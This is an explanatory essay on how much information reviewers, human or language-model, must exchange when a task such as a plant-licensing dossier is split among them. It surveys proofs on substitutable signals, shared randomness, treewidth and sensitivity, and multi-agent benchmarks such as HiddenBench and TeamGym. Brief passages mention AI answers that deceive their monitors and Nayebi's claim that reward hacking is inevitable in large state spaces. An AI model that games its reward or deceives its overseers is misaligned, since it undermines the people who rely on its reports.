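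The same evidence can be substitutes or complements, depending on the decision. Chen and Waggoner prove that signals which are independent once the true answer is known are always substitutes when the payoff is set by logarithmic scoring, but they may not be when it is set by squared error. Suppose 90 per cent of plants are safe, and two inspectors each independently judge a plant correctly 80 per cent of the time. The officer's expected squared error is 0.090 with no reports, 0.075 with one and 0.056 with both. The second report reduces the error more than the first because one bad report still leaves the plant 69 per cent likely to be safe, while two lower that to 36 per cent.

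Evidence can also mix substitutes and complements. In another of Chen and Waggoner's examples, both parties hold a copy of the same bit, and each also holds one of the two inputs to an exclusive-or. If the reward for predicting the shared bit is slightly higher, the two bundles count as weak substitutes, even though each contains an input that is useless without the other party's input. Two reviewers who have both read a dossier's summary, and who each hold one of the two pressures, are in much the same position.

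To rule out such hidden complements, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, introduced a stricter condition called rectangle substitutes. Let Alice's evidence be σ, Bob's τ, and the quantity they want to estimate Y. Take any set S of values that σ might have and any set T of values that τ might have. Write μ for the expected value of Y given whatever its subscripts list. The condition is that for every choice of S and T,

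E[(Y − μ_Sτ)²] − E[(Y − μ_στ)²] ≤ E[(Y − μ_ST)²] − E[(Y − μ_σT)²],

where all the averages are over cases in which σ is in S and τ is in T. The left side is how much Alice's evidence reduces the squared error of somebody who already has Bob's. The right side is how much it reduces the error of somebody who knows only S and T. Any conversation narrows the possibilities to some S and T, so the condition requires Alice's and Bob's evidence to remain substitutes whatever they have said so far.

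Under this condition, Frongillo and colleagues prove that any conversation that ends in agreement also ends close to the estimate the parties would reach by sharing everything. If a quarter of the mean squared difference between their estimates is at most ε, then each estimate has a mean squared distance of at most 10·ε^(1/3) from the fully informed one. This guarantee is weak at practical levels of accuracy. Guaranteeing a mean squared distance of 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, requires an ε of one in a billion, so the two estimates typically have to agree to within about 0.006 percentage points. The bound may be looser than necessary, since the paper also shows that some protocol gets close to the fully informed estimate with a number of bits that grows only with log(1/ε).

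If the condition fails by a small amount d on average, the limit rises to 10·ε^(1/3) + d. For exclusive-or, d is ¼, which is also the squared error of always answering 50 per cent, so the limit guarantees nothing better than that. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that requiring substitutes for every S and T is a strong condition. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), non-trivial cases satisfy it, even when each party might hold many different pieces of evidence.

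### Forecasters who learn from a track record

Real reviewers seldom share a correct prior. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead has the parties learn from repeated cases. Each day Alice and Bob see different features of a new case, take turns stating predictions, and then learn the true outcome. Each must avoid a certain kind of systematic error. For example, across all the days when Alice said 60 per cent and Bob then answered 30, no rule in a chosen class based on Bob's features should have predicted better than his 30 per cent.

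The guarantee compares their final predictions with a joint class of rules that use both parties' features. It requires that, for every joint distribution of features and outcomes, if some rule in the joint class has a smaller squared error than always predicting the average outcome, then some rule in Alice's class or in Bob's class does too. Under this weak-learning condition, the final predictions become, over many days, as accurate on average as the best rule in the joint class. The length of the conversation doesn't depend on how much data each party has.

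Linear rules of bounded size satisfy the condition, but how much the guarantee helps depends on the task. Suppose valve settings and burst pressures are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10 bar, so that the valve opens too late half the time. Always predicting 50 per cent has a mean squared error of 0.25. The best prediction from one pressure has an error of 0.167, and the best linear function of both pressures has an error of 0.083. Alice and Bob will therefore match 0.083 in the long run. In the connector example, however, the best linear function is a constant 50 per cent, so the guarantee does not ensure any improvement over always predicting 50 per cent.

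Collina and colleagues prove that their condition is strictly weaker than the substitutes condition and necessary for their approach. They also show that conversation matters, using an example in which no way of combining Alice's and Bob's first predictions matches the best joint rule, even though the best rules for Alice, for Bob and for both together are all linear.

The feedback is hard to get in practice. An officer who licenses a plant may wait decades to learn whether it was safe, and someone monitoring an AI system may never learn which of its answers were deceptive. Collina and colleagues also extend their result to ideal reasoners with a correct common prior, who need no feedback. Whatever that prior is, the estimate these reasoners agree on is at least as accurate as the best bounded linear function of all the evidence.

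### What probability reports leave out

Chu and Shen measured how much teams of language models lose when their members share only estimates. Their main tests used the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They generated the cases from known probabilities, so they could calculate the ideal answer to each.

In a detailed version of the connector example, one agent knows an order's connector type, capacity and temperature requirements, and another knows the product's specifications. The product is compatible if its connector type matches and its capacity and temperature ratings meet the requirements. When the agents reported probabilities and a formula combined them, the team judged 44 of 60 cases correctly. When the agents' messages contained the facts, it judged all 60 correctly. Both Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities,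 so better estimates would not have helped. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would be right about as often as the combined reports were.

Probability reports lose nothing if the agents' private observations are independent once the true answer and any shared evidence are known. In a monitoring task, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and all of them see the same inspection result. Chu and Shen combined their probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃ with the formula

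logit P = logit P₁ + logit P₂ + logit P₃ − 2 · logit P₀,

where logit P is the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), and P₀ is the probability given the inspection alone. The last term is needed because every agent has already counted the inspection. Suppose the machine is as likely to be faulty as not, an inspection that is right 75 per cent of the time finds a fault, and all three sensors agree. Each agent then gives odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying these gives 343 to 1, but the correct odds are about 38 to 1. For both models, the formula recovered the ideal answer in all 32 cases, while leaving out the correction made the predictions worse than simply averaging the probabilities. Shared context can therefore mislead a judge who treats reports as separate confirmations.

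Chu and Shen also derived how much any probability report must lose. They scored predictions by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so always answering 50 per cent costs 0.693. The predicted loss is

H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y, S is the shared evidence, P stands for the agents' exact probabilities and U for everything they saw.

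To test this, they gave two agents one noisy sensor reading each, plus one bit each of a two-bit code. The parity of the code was a further clue to the answer, but neither bit was informative alone. Some of the results for the 27-billion-parameter model, with sensors that are right 70 per cent of the time, were:

| How often the parity clue is wrong | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
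| 50% (useless) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30% | 0.060 | 0.057 |
| 10% | 0.275 | 0.290 |
| 2% | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| never | 0.541 | 0.541 |

The measured penalty was within 0.020 of the prediction in all nine settings, including three where the full evidence left the same uncertainty but the parity clue held different amounts of that evidence. The smaller model's results matched the theory less closely. Its probabilities were sometimes inaccurate, and it gave invalid answers in 19 of the 288 cases where it had all the evidence.

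### Asking first, or sharing a code

For questions that need a particular fact, the agents must also know which fact to send. Chu and Shen tested their lookup task with manuals of 16 and 64 entries and up to 64 tokens of messages. When the agent with the question asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When a fixed rule sent as many entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. The gap disappeared when all the agents could see the question from the start.

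It also disappeared when the sender used a compact code. If both sides know the order of the entries, the sender can leave out the labels and pack four entries into each hexadecimal digit. A 64-entry manual then fits into about 30 tokens, and the larger model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly without anyone asking first. The lower bound for the index problem still applies, but the manual is only 64 bits long, so the message is short.

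Longer codes were harder to read. The code for a manual of 1,024 entries took about 240 tokens, and the larger model found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases when limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens. With 32,768, it found all 25. Asking first also gave 25 correct answers with only 28 tokens of messages, but the agents used about eight times as much computation as the model reading the code with the 4,096-token limit.

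Some failures had nothing to do with information limits. Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, omitted the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did slightly worse with the ask-first approach than with the fixed rule. In the connector task, agents who took turns choosing facts under the 64-token limit got only 50 or 53 of the 60 cases right, depending on the model. The first speaker had room for its three relevant facts, but its instructions suggested sending at most two, and it often left out the temperature requirement. These were synthetic tasks with rigid message formats, so the size of such failures elsewhere is uncertain.

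### Context that only roughly matches

A code works only if both sides have the same key. Canonne, Guruswami and colleagues (2014), in *Communication with Imperfectly Shared Randomness*, studied parties whose keys differ slightly. Alice has a long random string, and Bob has a copy in which each bit has a small chance of being flipped. They proved that a task which takes k bits with identical strings takes at most on the order of

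min(2^k, k + log n)

bits with noisy copies, where n is the length of the inputs. For some tasks the exponential growth in k is unavoidable while 2^k is the smaller of the two. But the second term limits the damage. A 10-bit protocol for million-bit inputs grows to about 30 bits, ignoring constants. Equality still takes a constant number.

Canonne and colleagues also considered shorthand. If Alice and Bob have identical priors, she can give likely messages short codes and unlikely ones long codes, and the average length is then close to the entropy H of her messages. If Bob's probability for each message may differ from hers by a factor of up to 2^Δ, but they share identical random strings, a method due to Juba and colleagues needs about H + 2Δ bits plus a constant. A disagreement of up to a factor of eight therefore adds about six bits. Noisy strings lengthen the messages further, by about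 9 per cent if 1 per cent of the bits are flipped, again apart from a constant, because Alice uses longer code words that Bob can still recognise when his versions differ slightly from hers. A reviewer can therefore write "standard design, except for the valve" to a colleague whose idea of a standard design is a little different.

Disagreement about the question itself can do more harm. In *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (2015), Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues let Alice and Bob have slightly different functions in mind. They construct a case in which one bit would be enough if both knew exactly which function to compute. If their functions may differ on a small constant share of inputs, such as a fifth, any conversation that does noticeably better than guessing takes at least on the order of √n bits for inputs of n bits, or about 1,000 bits for million-bit inputs. The inputs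 are correlated, as two chapters about the same plant would be. Two reviewers might have a similar problem if one counts a valve as unsafe when it opens above the burst pressure, and the other when it opens above 90 per cent of it.

### When there is no common prior

People with different priors can share all their evidence and still disagree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes to overcome this. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, hold different priors about M tasks, each with D possible states. For every task, each pair of agents must bring their expected values for an objective within ε of each other, except with a small probability. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, this takes at least on the order of

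M · N² · log(1/ε) bits,

whatever protocol the agents use. For a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit changes beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first construct a common prior in a particular way, the bound rises to M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart their priors are.

He also gives a procedure that always works. The agents exchange expectations until what remains possible is compatible with a common prior, and then follow Aaronson's method. With overall failure probability δ, it takes on the order of

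M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

For three agents, five tasks, 1,000 states, and ε and δ at 0.1, the general lower bound is about 150 bits and the procedure needs about 2.7 billion messages, ignoring constants. The true requirement could be anywhere between the two. For a whole dossier, D is the number of possible dossiers, which makes even the first term of the procedure's message count too large to be practical.

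Agents with limited computing power do far worse in Nayebi's analysis, where they learn about each other's priors by random sampling. If two priors differ only on one very rare state, the agents may need about e^D samples to notice, where D is the number of states. For 20 states, that is around 500 million samples. Nayebi concludes that in large state spaces reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the measure of its success, is "globally inevitable". The theorem supports this only for agents who rely on such sampling. A worker who can search for the dangerous state, or recognise it in a file, may find it much sooner.

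The lower bounds also show only that difficult objectives and priors exist, not that any actual list of human values is among them. They grow only in proportion to the length of the list, and they don't concern accuracy. Two agents who each hold one bit of an exclusive-or meet Nayebi's criterion before sending anything, so a team can meet it and still miss the conflict over the relief valve.

Nayebi expects alignment to be more feasible when people agree on a small set of objectives, protocols exploit the structure of the task, and testing focuses on the states that matter most for safety. His framework also allows the agents to agree on just the best action rather than on every expected value. For instance, the officer's reviewers could disagree about a plant's exact risk and still agree that she should refuse the licence.

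## Do real tasks have the local structure that the objection assumes?

Many of the complex systems that people build and understand do have local structure. But that structure shortens workers' reports only if the split follows it, and the hard functions from the lower-bound proofs have local structure too.

### Near-decomposability

The classic argument for expecting local structure comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within subsystems and only weakly between them.

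His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles in each room nearly match after a few hours, but the rooms take days to even out. Between those two points, one thermometer per room is enough to measure the whole building. A worker in each room could therefore report a single number, however many cubicles the room has.

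Simon acknowledged that vanishingly few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but he considered such systems "far from rare" in nature. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. If there is a 1 per cent chance of interruption as each part is added, the second watchmaker takes thousands of times as long per watch. Complex forms should likewise evolve much sooner from stable parts.

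Some defenders of factored cognition similarly suggest that understanding a subject means dividing it into parts whose inner complexity one can ignore. A chapter may spend forty pages deriving a vessel's burst pressure, but the analysis of the rest of the plant depends only on the result, 6 bar. On this view, any subject that people understand is already divided into parts that can be summarized in short reports.

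Simon made two caveats that limit the argument. He noted that an outline leaves out detailed relations between subparts of different parts. The conflict between the valve in chapter 4 and the vessel in chapter 21 is one such relation. He also suggested that we may largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that have no hierarchy. If so, the systems we know well are a sample biased toward hierarchy.

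*Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about Simon's later work, identifies non-linearity as another problem. In Simon's building, heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature, so a weak link has a weak effect. By contrast, a relief valve that is set wrong may not affect its vessel for years and then let it burst during a single surge.

### Small sets and simple families

Some kinds of structure provably reduce communication. Håstad and Wigderson showed that if Alice's and Bob's sets have at most k elements each, deciding disjointness takes only on the order of k bits, however many elements n the sets could have come from. Their protocol uses public randomness:

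1. Alice and Bob read a series of random sets, each containing about half of the n elements.
2. Alice sends the position of the first random set that contains her whole set. Each one does so with probability 2^(−k), so its position takes about k bits.
3. Bob discards all his elements outside that random set, since Alice can't have any of them. If their sets are disjoint, he discards about half of what he holds.
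4. They swap roles and repeat until one of them has nothing left.

Neither party discards a common element, so if the exchange runs well past its expected length, they answer "not disjoint". The shrinking messages add up to about 3k bits, plus a few for each round. If each party has k = 50 names from a directory of a million, the total is a little over 150 bits. But Alice would have to search through about 2⁵⁰ random sets, so in practice she would list her names instead, which takes 1,000 bits.

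Large sets can also have short descriptions if they come from a simple family. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how varied a family of sets is. A family shatters a group of elements if, for every selection from the group, some set in the family contains the selected elements and none of the others in the group. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the family shatters.

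For example, the family of all runs of consecutive pages in a file has VC dimension 2. For any two pages that aren't next to each other, some run contains both, some run contains neither, and each page is in a run that excludes the other. This fails for any three pages, because every run that contains the first and third also contains the second.

A result called the Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a family with VC dimension d on n elements has at most (en/d)^d sets, where e is about 2.718. Alice can therefore tell Bob exactly which set she holds in about

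d · log₂(en/d) bits.

For a run of pages in a million-page file, this is about 41 bits, about as many as it takes to send the first and last page numbers.

If Alice sends Bob a single report, a high VC dimension means the report must be long. When her possible sets shatter d elements, her set can encode any table of d bits, and Bob may need any one entry, as in the index problem. *The Learning and Communication Complexity of Subsequence Containment* (2021) repeats a known proof that disjointness has the highest possible VC dimension, n, and shows that the dimension is still at least k for sets of size k when k is at most n/2.

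### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how close a network is to being a tree. In a network of dependencies, each point is an item, such as a pressure or a valve setting, and a link joins two items that directly affect each other. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, give the standard definition. It groups the points into overlapping bags and arranges the bags in a tree, under three conditions:

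- Every point is in at least one bag.
- The two ends of every link appear together in some bag.
- The bags that contain any given point form a connected part of the tree.

The width of the arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. A chain A–B–C–D has treewidth 1, with bags {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D}. Adding a link from D to A makes it a ring with treewidth 2, for which the bags are {A, B, C} and {A, C, D}. If all four points are linked to one another, they must share a bag, so the treewidth is 3.

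Any link between two neighbouring bags divides the network into two sides that affect each other only through the points in both bags. If the network has treewidth w, the bags can be chosen so that there are at most w such points. If these points are fixed figures in a dossier, a worker on one side can just report them. If the officer instead asks whether any combination of valve positions is dangerous, the worker may have to report which combinations of the shared valves are possible on that side. That takes 1,024 bits for ten open-or-closed valves, and each additional valve doubles that number.

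A computer program's flow graph shows which instructions can follow which. Thorup proved in 1998 that this graph has low treewidth, at most 6 however long the program is, if the program has no "goto" instructions, which jump to arbitrary places. The graph omits other dependencies, such as those between distant lines that use the same variable.

Maniu and colleagues estimated the treewidth of 25 real networks. Computing it exactly is feasible only for networks of a few dozen points, so they calculated lower and upper bounds. For an upper bound, they removed the points one by one, each time linking the removed point's neighbours to one another, and took the largest number of neighbours any point had when it was removed.

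| Network | Points | Treewidth is between |
|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 10 and 18 |
| Royal family trees | 3,007 | 11 and 24 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 142 and 247 |
| Enron e-mails | 36,692 | 257 and 1,989 |
| Wikipedia links | 252,335 | 1,007 and 19,876 |

The power grid and the Facebook network have similar numbers of points, but every tree-like arrangement of the Facebook network has a width of at least 142. Many such networks have a tree-like fringe around a dense core, which Maniu and colleagues tried removing. The remaining core could be as small as 10 per cent of the original in infrastructure networks, but in social networks, trying to break up the core fully added so many links that the core grew much larger than the original network.

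A plant's pipework may well resemble the power grid. But a monitor for coordinated misuse has to examine the contacts among thousands of accounts, and those probably look more like Facebook's network.

### How many conditions cause a failure?

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied reports of real software failures and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. For example, a crash that happens only when the battery is low and an alarm is muted requires two conditions. The table shows the percentage of failures that required no more than the stated number of conditions.

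| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

None of the failures needed more than six conditions. This is good evidence against parity-like faults, in which every setting matters at once. But the sample may be biased in the way Simon suggested, because a failure that needs ten conditions rarely occurs and is hard to diagnose when it does.

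The table is less reassuring about conflicts between two parts. In the browser, 47 per cent of the failures needed exactly two conditions, like the conflict over the relief valve. A dossier with 9,000 figures contains about 40 million pairs, and an officer who knows that a fault involves only one pair still doesn't know which one.

### The sensitivity of judgements about language

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of positions where changing only that position changes the answer. The parity of n bits has sensitivity n at every input. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) adapted this measure to language and applied it to 15 tasks, using at least 150 examples for most of them.

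The researchers divided each text into non-overlapping pieces, which could be single words or longer stretches. For each piece, the language model XLNet generated ten plausible replacements, and for most tasks another model, RoBERTa, classified the resulting texts. A piece scored close to 1 if the replacements led to opposite answers about equally often, and 0 if the answer never changed. The block sensitivity of a text is the highest total score of any such division. The researchers could try only some of the divisions, so their figures are lower bounds.

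Simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, mostly scored below 3. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scored 0.93, because the other adjectives still signal approval after one is changed. The highest averages came from tasks that require reasoning, such as deciding whether one passage implies another. In one example, a passage about Steve Jobs resigning from Apple implies that he had worked there, and the models found five places where a plausible change reverses the answer. Human judgements of the altered texts confirmed that deciding implication is more sensitive than judging reviews.

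Low sensitivity can guarantee short messages. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that sensitivity measures are polynomially related to decision tree depth. This depth is the number of positions one must read to find the answer when each choice of position can depend on the values already read. For functions of bits, the depth is at most the cube of the largest block sensitivity, so if the largest block sensitivity is 3, reading 27 positions is enough. Alice and Bob both know the tree, so whoever holds the next bit announces it, and the conversation takes at most 27 bits.

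The scores that Hahn and colleagues measured don't give this guarantee, because they are averages that weight each change by its likelihood. A figure that reverses the officer's verdict in one of every 100 plausible versions of a chapter adds only 0.04 to the score. A task could therefore score low and still contain rare conflicts that take many bits to find. The texts were also short. As they got longer, sensitivity levelled off for simple classification but kept rising for the harder tasks, which are closer to reviewing a dossier.

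### Dependence across long texts

*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) also measures how much distant parts of a text depend on each other. It splits passages from old books and Wikipedia into halves and uses Llama 3.1 405B to estimate the mutual information between them, mainly by comparing how well the model predicts the second half with and without the first.

The mutual information grew as a power of the length, L^β, across thousands of tokens. A later paper, *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026), summarises the estimates of β as roughly 0.57 to 0.76. At those values, the halves of a text ten times as long would share about four to six times as much information. For uneven splits of a 4,000-token text, the fitted curves of Chen and colleagues give roughly 2,000 bits, which would easily fit in half a page.

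Long-range correlation doesn't by itself require long reports. Chen and colleagues imagine a text in which every token is the same. Any two tokens are perfectly correlated, however far apart, yet the two halves share only one token's worth of information. Similarly, if a dossier repeats the plant's name in every chapter, one line is enough to report the name.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that language models' predictions of web text and Wikipedia articles kept improving as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. They take this as evidence of direct dependence across those distances, but they also consider the alternative that each local group of words depends on a common hidden variable, such as the topic. If a few words are enough to describe that variable, the workers could include it in their reports.

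Lufkin and colleagues measured how much each doubling of the context improves a model's prediction of the next 32 tokens, and found the same pattern at every length they studied. Under their theory, exponents of 0.57 to 0.76 mean that each doubling helps 15 to 26 per cent less than the previous one. So there is no natural chapter length beyond which dependence stops, although text matters less the further away it is.

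These results would set a minimum report length if the reader had to continue the text as well as someone who had read all of it. Chen and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for language models, whose memory of the past must grow at least as fast as the mutual information. The licensing officer's task is much narrower, since she only wants to know whether the plant is safe.

Mutual information also doesn't determine how hard her question is. Two independent random strings of a million bits have no mutual information, yet computing their joint parity takes two bits of communication and computing their inner product takes about a million. Lufkin and colleagues stress that their findings describe a source of texts rather than any particular document, so the findings are even less informative about a single conflict in one dossier.

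### When the split cuts across the structure

Disjointness and inner product are themselves highly local. If we link each of Alice's bits to Bob's bit at the same position, the network consists of n separate pairs and has treewidth 1. Both problems need long messages only because the split between Alice and Bob separates the two bits in every pair.

Whether the officer benefits from local structure therefore depends on how she divides the dossier. If its chapters follow engineering disciplines, for example, she can regroup the material so that each reviewer sees everything about one part of the plant. In a network with low treewidth, such as the power grid, she can find divisions with few connections between the parts. In a dense network like Facebook's, regrouping may only move the problem to other pairs.

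If she can't reorganise the chapters, the length of the reports depends on how many possible conflicts each reviewer must consider and how regular those conflicts are. The relief valve is an easy case. It allows every pressure up to 8 bar, and every pressure from 6 bar upwards is dangerous, so each reviewer can describe a whole range with one number. Sets of this kind have VC dimension 1. An irregular list, such as the times when somebody disabled an alarm, may have no description much shorter than itself, so comparing two such lists can take as much communication as disjointness in general. *On Communication Complexity of Classification Problems* (2017) notes that somebody who knows a common element can show that two sets overlap by naming it, which takes only about log n bits. If nobody knows one, the reviewers must find it first.

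Records of database queries suggest that people mostly ask structurally simple questions, even about data with a complicated structure. Maniu and colleagues cite a study of more than 15 million queries in which nearly all had treewidth 1, fewer than 0.003 per cent had treewidth 2, and one had treewidth 3. But a simple query can still require a lot of communication. One of the simplest queries, whether any name appears on both of two lists, is the disjointness problem with the answer reversed.

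## What happens when people and language models work on divided tasks?

A divided review can fail for reasons unrelated to communication bounds. Suppose the licensing officer approves a plant whose relief valve opens above the burst pressure of its vessel. Half-page reports may have been too short for all the figures that might conflict, so nobody could have found the problem from them. But the reviewer of chapter 21 may also have misread the burst pressure, or left it out despite having room. Or the reports may have included both pressures, and the officer failed to compare them. Lower bounds concern only the first failure. Better reviewers or a more careful officer could prevent the others.

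Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, turn this distinction into a formula for language models that read a long text in chunks. Each worker reads one chunk, and a manager model combines their reports. The share of the ideal score that such a system keeps is

ρ_task · ρ_aggregator · ρ_model.

Here ρ_task is the share of the ideal score that the best possible manager could reach with perfect reports in a given format. The factor ρ_aggregator is the actual manager's score divided by the best manager's, both with perfect reports, and ρ_model is the fraction of the actual manager's score that remains when the workers' real reports replace the perfect ones. If the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the system keeps 36 per cent of the ideal score, and worker errors cause the largest loss.

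A low ρ_task can reflect the instructions given to the workers as well as a limit on communication. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list, and one worker has 3, 8 and 9 while another has 5, 6 and 7. If each reports the second smallest number in its own part, the manager receives 8 and 6 and can't work out that the answer is 5. The manager can find the answer if each worker reports its two smallest numbers, which adds only one number per worker. Xu and colleagues used a separate planner model to rewrite the instructions in this way.

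### Relays and one-step arguments

The first experiments used people. In Ought's relay programming, a programmer worked on a problem for a short time, then handed code and notes to a newcomer to continue from. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020) describes the same format for math problems. These relays divided the working time but not the input, since every player could read the full problem. A relay can fail because a newcomer needs most of a turn to understand the notes, even if the crucial idea would fit in one line. Relay failures are therefore weak evidence about how many bits people must exchange when the input is divided.

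Ought divided the input in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Participants judged short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step, such as a claim and the quotations offered as support, without the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the false claims because their arguments contained steps that looked implausible even in isolation.

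However, participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Small error rates are enough to make it brittle. If people judge each step correctly 90 per cent of the time, and an argument passes only when they accept all five of its steps, a sound argument passes 59 per cent of the time.

Most of that disagreement counts as worker error, though splitting the task may have added to it. A quotation taken out of context can make a false claim look well supported, and someone who sees only that step cannot check the context. Ought expected the results to improve with clearer guidelines for participants, larger arguments and more kinds of evidence.

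### Facts that nobody mentions

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied groups in which each member knows something the others don't. In a "hidden profile" task, the facts everybody knows favour a wrong choice, but the facts that each member alone knows would together reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

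In one task, four agents must choose among three places to go in an emergency. They all know that West City lies across a bridge, that East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and that both offer better shelter than North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge alone, but together they do, which makes them complements in the terms used for shared priors. The other two agents hold a pair of facts that rule out the tunnel in the same way, which leaves North Hill.

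Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 30.1 per cent when agents each had only some of the facts and discussed the choice.

The missing facts are a few short sentences, so the agents could easily have repeated them word for word. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but had failed because they agreed on an answer before sharing them.

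Asking the agents to share all their information helped much less than forcing them to. On three tasks, asking brought GPT-4.1 to 46.7 per cent, while one agent with all the facts reached 73.3 per cent. A more structured discussion worked better. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80 per cent on the 18 tasks, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 per cent.

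People have a milder form of the same problem. On the three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to human groups, 38.5 per cent of answers were right after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent when people had all the facts from the start.

The figure of 30.1 per cent doesn't describe ordinary divided work. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed with partial facts and usually succeeded with all of them. They added eight tasks they had designed themselves or adapted from studies of people. Scores also varied widely between models. After discussion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.1 per cent, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower than it did when given all the facts.

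In later work, *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) added a controller that chooses which agent speaks next and decides whether to ask for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge to the leading answer. Across 12 models, this improved on fixed turn-taking, and it sometimes beat a group in which every agent saw all the evidence. But *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reports that copies of an open-weight model did worse than random guessing among the four options when they debated hidden-profile tasks with divided evidence. A group that relies on the shared facts can do worse than chance because those facts favour a wrong answer.

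### From facts to documents

HiddenBench gives each agent its facts, whereas a reviewer of a chapter has to find them first. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of finding facts separately from the difficulty that HiddenBench tests, using decisions based on contracts, regulations, company filings, medical records, biomedical papers and software. For each decision, they identified a minimal set of facts supporting the correct answer, meaning that the answer is unsupported if any one fact is removed.

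They then compared three arrangements. In the first, one model received all the facts. In the second, each member of a team received one fact, and a coordinator questioned the members before deciding. In the third, the members received source documents that contained their facts. Across eight models and 12 sets of tasks, dividing the facts lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and giving the members documents instead of facts lowered it by another 19.9.

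The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two of Qwen3. GPT-5.5 was the strongest, and on many tasks its success rate fell much less than the average when the facts were divided. The table shows its success rates in per cent, including those for a fourth arrangement in which one model read all the documents.

| Task | All facts, one model | Facts divided | Documents divided | All documents, one model |
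|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations | 93.3 | 91.1 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| Company filings | 86.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| Annual reports | 100.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| Medical records | 96.6 | 65.5 | 37.9 | 31.0 |
| Biomedical papers | 93.3 | 88.9 | 20.0 | 31.1 |

For tax calculations, GPT-5.5 did almost as well with divided facts as with all of them, so short messages between the members were enough. The score fell sharply when the members had to find the facts in documents. Dividing the documents could have caused some of that loss, because what matters in one document can depend on what another contains. But a single model with every document also failed on most of the calculations, which suggests that finding the facts was the larger problem.

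The first column overstates GPT-5.5's ability because Park and colleagues kept only tasks that it had solved at least once with all the facts. The last column understates what the model could do with whole documents, particularly in finance, where 18 of its 60 runs produced no usable answer and were counted as wrong.

Divided software tasks were harder. When the facts were divided, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 84.4 to 43.8 per cent on questions about a codebase and from 72.2 to 19.4 per cent on code repairs. The repair tests covered only 12 tasks and allowed only five rounds of edits.

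Some of the average loss came from formatting rather than the content of the messages. Across all three arrangements of the legal tasks, 280 runs failed because the software couldn't parse a reply, and 254 of those were runs with the two Claude models. On one set of merger agreements, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 96.7 per cent to 3.3 per cent. Without the two Claude models, the average legal loss from dividing the facts was still 20.4 points, so formatting explains some large individual drops but little of the overall pattern.

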